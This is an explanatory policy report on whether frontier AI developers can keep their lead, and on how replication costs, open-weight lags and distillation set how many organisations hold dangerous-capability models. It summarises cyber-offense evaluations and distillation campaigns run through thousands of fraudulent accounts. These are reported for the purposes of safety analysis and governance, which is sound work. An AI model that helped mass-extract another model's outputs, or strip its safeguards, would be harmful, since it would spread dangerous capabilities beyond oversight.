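# Can frontier AI developers keep a competitive advantage, and how many organisations must then meet safety standards?

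## What is a lasting competitive advantage, and why does it matter for AI safety?

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies do this, at a cost of billions of dollars a year, and others follow some months behind. Whether the leaders can stay ahead mainly concerns investors, but it also affects safety. If rivals can match a leading model quickly and cheaply, many organisations will hold systems that could do serious harm, and rules that cover only today's leaders will miss most of them. Otherwise, a handful of companies will hold the responsibility for safety and the power that goes with it.

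### What frontier developers make and sell

A model is a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer uses to turn a request into text, program code or images. The developer sets these numbers by training, in which specialised chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the parameters step by step. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and laws often use it as a proxy for capability. Training is the expensive part. Once it ends, the same file can serve any number of customers, and each answer takes only a little more computing.

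Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, compared with $2.38 billion on serving customers. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image, while individuals can subscribe monthly, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Token prices vary considerably. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

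AI companies often quote a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rather than the revenue they booked over a year. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion between April and June 2026, a run rate of about $46 billion, but it booked only $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

Three companies can fairly be counted as frontier developers in December 2026, though the number depends a little on where one draws the line. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly qualify. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave them the top five places in its ranking and put Google next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race. That seems to underrate Google, because Claude Fable 5.2 had to pass Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place in the same ranking in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* recounts.

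Meta and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States are behind them, as are Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of GLM) in China. Several of these companies publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Economists use the term *market structure* for how many firms compete, how large each is, and how easily others can enter.

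### Three tests of a lasting advantage

A *sustainable competitive advantage* is an ability to earn more than rivals that persists after they have tried to imitate it. A current lead is therefore weak evidence of a lasting advantage. Two of the standard tests come from the economist David Teece, who published "Profiting from Technological Innovation" in 1986 because innovators often lost out to companies that came later. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, gives several examples. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business.

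Teece first considers *appropriability*, the extent to which an innovator can use secrecy, law or technical difficulty to stop others from using what it has learned. He thinks strong protection is the exception. Patents protect less in practice than in theory, in his view, because rivals can often invent around them at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell its product without revealing how it works. Written know-how spreads faster than know-how that exists only in people's skills. His example of strong protection is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and his example of weak protection is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone who has read about it can use.

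A frontier developer has some protection of this kind, because it can keep its model's parameters on its own servers and sell only the answers. But a rival can train its own model on those answers to acquire some of the original model's abilities, a technique called *distillation*.

The second test is about *complementary assets*, which are the other things a firm needs to earn money from an innovation, such as chips, data centres, distribution and customer relationships. Teece sorts them by how much they and the innovation depend on each other.

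- Generic assets serve many purposes. A maker of running shoes can use mostly ordinary equipment, so no supplier has much of a hold over it.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction only.
- Cospecialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and that equipment was of little use without the engine.

Who profits from an innovation depends on both appropriability and complementary assets. If the innovation is hard to copy, the innovator has time to build or buy the complementary assets it lacks. If it is easy to copy, competitors soon have the technology too, and the profit tends to go to whoever controls the scarce specialised asset. Teece thinks the owner of that asset could conceivably take all of the profit in the rare case where they have an airtight monopoly over it.

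While firms are still trying out competing designs, sales are small and complementary assets matter little. Once one design dominates, firms compete on price and scale, and access to these assets becomes critical. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's argument to generative AI and expect control of these assets to concentrate the market in a few firms.

The third test concerns a firm's own resources and comes from the management scholar Jay Barney. In *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991), he assumed that companies hold different resources and that these differences last. He argued that a resource can support a lasting lead only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. Lockett et al. (2009) explain "valuable" as helping the firm to exploit an opportunity or neutralise a threat, and "rare" as limited in supply.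 The condition about substitutes matters because a rival that cannot discover a developer's secret training method may reach the same result by a different method, which would make the secret much less valuable.

How hard an AI model is to imitate can be measured by replication cost and lead time. *Replication cost* is the money and time a rival must spend to match the model's capability. Money alone is not always enough. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Apple, after delays to its own AI plans, agreed in January 2026 to base its future models on Google's Gemini. *Lead time* is the number of months between one developer reaching a capability and a given rival matching it. *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reports a measurement from October in which the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to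 seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### How EMI lost the CT scanner

Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI, a British electronics and record company, developed it from the research of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was valuable and at first nobody else had one, but it was not hard to imitate. Once EMI had sold some machines, competitors could take one apart and copy its essential features, and patents gave limited protection.

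EMI also lacked the complementary assets. The scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing, which EMI could not supply and was slow to see the need for. General Electric and Technicare could already provide both, and they had experienced sales staff and a good reputation among hospitals. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize, EMI's scanner business collapsed and the company had to be rescued by Thorn, another British firm.

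EMI's failure has other possible explanations. In 1977 the US government began to require official approval for hospital purchases of this size, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. Teece also blames EMI's strategy, since a partnership with a company like Siemens could probably have supplied what it lacked. He argues from chosen cases throughout, so his framework is a good guide to why an innovator loses, but not to how often this happens. He contrasts EMI with the IBM PC of 1981, which used ordinary technology and standard parts but succeeded because of IBM's reputation and access to shops, and because outside firms wrote software for it.

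### From competitive advantage to safety standards

By the late 1970s at least three companies could build a CT scanner, whichever of them made money from it. For a safety regulator the number of capable builders matters more than the division of the profits. The link from economics to safety runs like this:

1. A developer trains a model that crosses a *capability threshold*, a fixed level of ability above which a model could cause severe harm if someone misused it or controlled it badly.
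2. The replication cost of that model determines who else can afford to match it, and when.
3. Complementary assets narrow the field. An organisation that knows the method but cannot get enough chips cannot train the model.
4. Any organisation that ends up with such a model may be a *safety-relevant actor*: one whose failure to meet a safety standard could by itself cause the harm that the standard exists to prevent. The standard has to cover every one of them.

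Weak appropriability can break this chain. If a developer publishes its model's weights, or a thief steals them, others can use the model without repeating the training and need only the hardware to run it.

Some complementary assets, such as loyal customers and a large sales force, protect the leader's profits but don't keep a dangerous model from a government agency or criminal group that has no intention of selling anything. A developer can therefore keep its commercial advantage for years while the capability spreads widely.

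### Frontier count and threshold count

"How many organisations?" can refer to two different counts. The *frontier count* is the number of developers at the current frontier. The *threshold count* is the number of organisations that hold a model above a fixed capability threshold. Because the frontier moves up every few months while the threshold stays the same, the two counts can become very different.

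Suppose, as an invented example, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test.

| Year | Best score | Cost of training a model that scores 100 | Frontier count | Threshold count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 billion | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 120 | $300 million | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 140 | $90 million | 4 | 30 |

In year 1, four developers reach a score of 100 and nobody else comes close. In year 2, those four reach 120, and six followers train models that score 100. In year 3, two more followers do the same, and one follower publishes its model's weights. Eighteen organisations that could never have trained such a model download it and run it on their own machines, so thirty organisations now have a model that scores at least 100. Anyone who looked only at the top of the rankings would have seen the same four developers every year, and might have thought that an agreement among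 them was enough.

It would not be enough for harms that a single careless or hostile holder can cause, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough, even if four companies have since built better ones. If each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one failure in a year among *n* holders is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 8 per cent for four holders and 45 per cent for thirty. Real organisations are neither independent nor equally careful, so these figures are only illustrative, but the risk rises with the threshold count even if no holder becomes less safe.

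A controlled experiment from November 2026 shows why the threshold count matters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports. GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, which is probably harder than building attacks from patches, so the restriction may well give defenders more time. But it doesn't affect what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

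Other harms depend on the frontier count. A developer that fears losing its place may test a model less before releasing it, and the rivals it has in mind are the three or four beside it, not the twenty-six behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that any slowdown has to be industry-wide. Another risk is that AI systems speed up AI research itself, which would show first at the developers with the best systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require AI labs to track and publish signs of this. A very low frontier count is also dangerous, because it leaves a powerful technology under the control of one or two companies.

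A single harm can also move from one count to the other as a model ages. When a capability is new, only the frontier developers have it, and they can warn the people it threatens. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* in December 2026, after US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and that some of them could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. Software makers can use the lead time to repair what the new capability would break. The threshold count starts to rise once that time runs out.

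## How fast and how cheaply can a rival rebuild a frontier model?

Rivals have usually needed four to nine months to match a leading AI model. Rebuilding a model that is a year or two old costs a small fraction of what its developer paid, because training methods and chips improve every year. But matching the newest model keeps getting more expensive, because the leaders use several times more computing power each year.

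### How long does one model stay on top?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 17 models held first place in turn between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

The seven-week figure understates how long companies lead, because it is measured per model and a company often replaces its own model in first place. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's o1 replaced it 96 days later and stayed there for another 98 days, so the company led without a break for more than six months. In 2025, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro held first place in succession, and OpenAI led for at least four months.

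Epoch also treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. At the end of the record, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, although either score could easily be off by several points. Epoch thinks several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

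Companies with similar teams and computing power can therefore overtake one another within weeks or months. We can't infer much from this about organisations that start further behind.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of how far followers lag behind the frontier concern open-weight models. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are usually similar. But not every leading Chinese model is open. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2 on Epoch's index in May 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level six months earlier.

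Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, a rule that favoured the open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

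The lag can differ widely between skills, which a single average doesn't show, and skill at cyberattacks matters more for safety than most. The best measurement from mid-2026 is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. It estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

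The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. One imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and nobody defends them. Still, an attack with many steps is closer to what a real attacker does, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

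All these lags measure the age of the leading model a follower has just matched. They don't predict when the follower will match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from the Artificial Analysis ranking. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already available and had 60 points. AISI gives a similar warning about cyber skills. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever seen, and nobody knows how quickly open-weight models will repeat them.

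### Do the tests understate the gap?

Developers' own published results probably understate how far their models trail the frontier. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results made the model look about as capable as American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

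CAISI uses a method from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. CAISI then fits these values to all the results, which lets it compare models across easy and hard tests. It chose the tests before it saw any results, and two of them use questions that are not public.

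| Test | Held out from developers? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | No | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | No | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes, mostly | 79% | 46% |

The first three tests suggest that DeepSeek had almost caught up, but it was more than 30 percentage points behind on the two held-out tests. One explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for well-known tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible because such models tend to do worse on private tests. It can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek was also far behind on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI does not list as held out. Another explanation is that the best models answer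 almost every question on the mathematics test correctly, so it can't measure how much better one of them is.

The measured lag also depends on which follower is chosen. Epoch's own index likewise puts DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, at about 150 points, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier and scored 151.4, so one Chinese company's lag can differ from China's.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how easily a single ranking can mislead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A Bloomberg Businessweek test seemed to support this. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), seven American and Chinese models had to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop from the same instructions,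 and most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. This comparison is useful for someone who needs a website, but it is weak evidence of which model is more capable, because nearly every model can finish the task.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days after the Axios article, reports different results on harder tasks. On the same simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The two institutes did not estimate from these results how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

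However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models. Kimi K3 is clearly worse at the attack, but an attacker who can run it repeatedly needs only one success. A follower can therefore matter for the threshold count well before it has caught up.

Comparisons of released models also miss unreleased ones. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its table lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician from May 2026, as unreleased and without a score. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, a rival that matches it in September seems to be three months behind but is actually eight months behind. Followers may have unreleased models too, but they have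 less reason to wait if they win customers through strong releases. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the gap between released models.

However, AISI has probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

By the end of 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. Epoch's October measurement of cyber skills put it at six to seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, on which the lag was about seven months.

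Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecast in late November that the gap could reach nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. The forecast fits the Artificial Analysis ranking at the time, in which Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. But some of that difference arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Six to seven months is probably the best estimate for late 2026, with a larger gap on long and difficult tasks.

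### What does it cost to rebuild a model?

The compute needed to train a model depends mainly on its size and the amount of training data. A common approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A rival that starts later can reach the same capability for less money, for two reasons. Better training methods and better data reduce the number of operations it needs, which is a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*. Better chips also give it more operations for each dollar. Suppose the original model cost C₀ to train, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, and computing per dollar grows by a factor *h*. After *t* years, the cost of matching the original is:

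C(t) = C₀ / (a·h)ᵗ

Suppose a model cost $1 billion and a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, so *h* = 1.35. If *a* = 3, the cost of rebuilding the model falls by a factor of 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 each year. Over two years it falls by a factor of 4.05² ≈ 16.4, to about $61 million. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Time since the original | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
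| 6 months | $497 million | $351 million | $215 million |
| 1 year | $247 million | $123 million | $46 million |
| 2 years | $61 million | $15 million | $2 million |

The lower two values of *a* follow Ho and colleagues (December 2025), and the highest follows the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (December 2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The value of *h* matters much less, because over two years cheaper computing cuts the cost by a factor of only 1.8, while better methods cut it by a factor of 9 to 256.

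The formula covers only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data, experiments and failed runs, which can easily cost more than the final run. Anthropic, for example, spent its $5.93 billion in half a year on much more than one model. A follower can skip some of the experiments because it already knows that the goal is achievable and often roughly how to reach it. But it still needs people who can train a large model, so $2 million would not be enough for an organisation starting from nothing.

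Running a finished model costs far less than building one. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

### Why do the efficiency estimates differ so much?

A factor of 3 a year and a factor of 16 a year imply very different worlds, so it is worth asking where the difference comes from. Much of it seems to come from people measuring different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models from between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Their data give at least three answers:

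- Between early 2023 and late 2024, the methods that all developers share became 7.5 times more efficient. That is roughly a factor of 3 a year.
- Among ten major developers, the compute of the smallest model that scored at least 15 per cent (after a correction for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. If this took about two years, the factor is 7 a year.
- With small developers included, the compute needed for that score fell by a factor of almost 8,000, or about 90 a year.

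The first figure describes an average developer that adopts what everyone else has learned. The others follow whichever model was cheapest at the time, so they also include the effects of private tricks and good luck. A score of 15 per cent is also very low, and a small model that barely reaches it may lack the other abilities of the large model it matches. The cost of rebuilding a frontier model may fall much more slowly.

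Epoch's data show the same problem for more recent models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached almost the same score about eight and a half months later with roughly a seventh of the compute. That works out at a factor of 15 a year, which seems to support the highest estimate. But the same calculation gives an implausible factor of several thousand a year for DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025, which matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after only three months with an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek was probably more efficient than Anthropic at reaching that score, or better at learning from existing models.

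Learning from existing models matters for the formula because the follower's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from. An estimate of *a* that includes this effect is right for a rival that can keep learning from the leader, but much too high for one that can't. So *a* = 3 is probably better for a developer working alone with published methods, and a value near 16 for the most skilled followers in good conditions. Epoch describes the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the calculation could also be wrong by a large factor.

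### Do the leaders have a secret sauce?

If a leader's results came mostly from techniques that nobody else knew, a rival with the same money and chips would still fall short. Mertens and colleagues tried to find out how often this is the case. For a model with score *y* and training compute *c*, they estimated:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + period + developer + remainder

The left side of the equation is the score in log-odds, which stops the scale from bunching up near 0 and 100 per cent. The "period" term captures progress that all developers share, while the "developer" term captures a developer's lasting advantage over others with the same compute. The remainder is whatever makes one model better or worse than its developer's usual standard. The estimated coefficient on compute, β, is about 0.79, so ten times more compute roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer.

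Compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and about 45 per cent within the major developers. Company-specific technique explained 14 to 34 per cent, depending on the sample, although the study's introduction gives a range of only 14 to 18 per cent. Some developers therefore seem to have useful techniques that others lack. For example, Microsoft used its compute about 60 times more efficiently than a typical small developer, while the figure for DeepSeek was only 2.3 times. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly small, and the study finds that technique matters most for small models.

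At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to their compute. They compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two, the score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company technique 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). On these numbers, more compute could account for the whole improvement.

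This would make it harder to protect a lead through secrecy and easier for rivals with enough money to catch up, but there are several reasons for caution.

Mertens and colleagues say that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of roughly 5,000, from 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, but their comparison starts from Llama 2, a weak model. GPT-4 came out in the same period, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2. Starting from GPT-4 would reduce both the growth in compute and the improvement to be explained. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published one. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose data came from that source, and compute remained the main driver of frontier progress.

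The evidence is also weakest for the companies that matter most here. In the main regression, the estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Between 32 and 47 per cent of the variation remains unexplained. Some of this could be due to secret techniques, because the "developer" term captures only lasting company advantages and would miss a method that one company discovers one year and others copy the next.

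The study's most serious limitation is that it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every leading model is now a reasoning model, and compute seems to explain less about their performance. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that GPT-5, released a month later, used 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. One pair of models isn't enough to refute a study of 809, but technique may well matter more at the frontier now than it did in early 2025.

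Even so, secret techniques alone don't seem enough to hold off rivals for long. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a developer with typical efficiency could match one twice as efficient by using twice the compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing. This still seems right, as long as the leaders' methods continue to reach others within a year or so.

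### Last year's model and this year's model

The replication formula assumes a fixed target, but a company competing at the frontier has to match models that keep improving. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025 imply that the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 24 in 28 months, or almost fourfold a year. If a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, the cost of the largest run still grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest would cost $2.9 billion next year and $8.4 billion the year after. These figures rest on one speculative estimate, and growth this fast may not continue. GPT-5 also shows that a leading model doesn't always need the largest run.

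Together, the two trends determine how much it costs to stay a fixed time behind the leader. A company that is always six months behind trains a smaller model than the leader's current one, because its target is older, and trains it more efficiently. With compute growing 3.9-fold a year and training efficiency improving *a*-fold, the company spends 1/(3.9·*a*)^0.5 of what the leader spends, which is about 29 per cent if *a* = 3 and 13 per cent if *a* = 16. For a company a year behind, the/spending falls to between 2 and 9 per cent.

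The real followers seem to manage with even less. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, although Chinese models are only about half a year behind. National totals include the chips that serve customers, so they are a poor guide to any single training run. But such a large difference suggests that Chinese developers gain more from following than cheap computing. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding behind another to save effort, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If this is right, following roughly halves their lag, and they would find it much harder to take the lead than to stay near it.

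The follower's costs also keep growing despite its discount, because it pays a fixed share of a rapidly rising amount. If staying six months behind costs $200 million this year, it will cost about $1.7 billion in two years at the same rates. Many companies that can afford to follow today will eventually have to drop out or accept a longer lag.

By contrast, the cost falls over time for an organisation that only wants a model above a fixed level of danger. If such a model cost $1 billion to train in 2026, matching it would cost between $2 million and $61 million in 2028, so the organisation can wait until the price falls within its budget.

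## Can rivals copy a leading model instead of rebuilding it?

Copying can shorten the time a rival needs to catch up. A rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers, hire the people who built it, read what its developer publishes, or steal the weights. Some developers also release their weights openly. A rival gets a complete model only through theft or open release, but the other methods still save time and money, and the law does little to prevent them.

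### What distillation passes on

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model trained on them the "student". Developers routinely distil their own models to produce cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

The student's developer saves money because it can reuse each expensive answer. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another model translate them, and got 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

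Early research suggested that models trained on a stronger model's outputs learned little more than its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models hardly improved on tests of tasks that the training examples did not cover.

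Reasoning models have made distillation more effective, because a student model can now learn from the steps of a solution as well as the answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The student solved about 73 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 80 per cent for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher, solved only 47 per cent.

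The benefits may spread beyond the subjects a rival asks about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation can improve dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity even when the answers contain little about either. Anthropic wants tougher action against distillation, so this finding needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, though, because better reasoning helps with almost any task. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained on its answers.

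Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. According to a White House memo of April 2026, summarised by ASIS International, distilled products can appear to match the original on selected tests. This fits DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's held-out tests, although outsiders don't know how much of V4 Pro came from distillation.

The student model's developer also needs chips. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek released V4 late because it first tried and failed to train it on Huawei's processors. V4 handles only text, which a Chinese technology blogger blamed on shortages of computing power and cash.

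Finally, rivals can distil a model only if they can access it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Keeping a model private seems to protect it well, but the developer gives up most of the revenue the model could have earned.

### How much copying have developers found?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

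| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 0.4 million (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

The seventh company is SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. They cover different periods, and better detection could explain some of the increase since February, so they are a poor guide to how fast distillation is growing.

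This much data would be cheap even at full price. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $12 million at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. At 20,000 tokens each, they would cost about $121 million, which is only about 2 per cent of Anthropic's half-yearly spending on computing for its own use. The comparison is rough because Alibaba also has to pay for its own training, and it used older Claude models with different prices.

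OpenAI's evidence is smaller and less certain. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI also found related activity among more than 15,000 users, which it stopped by 28 July. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI gave no success rate.

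The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

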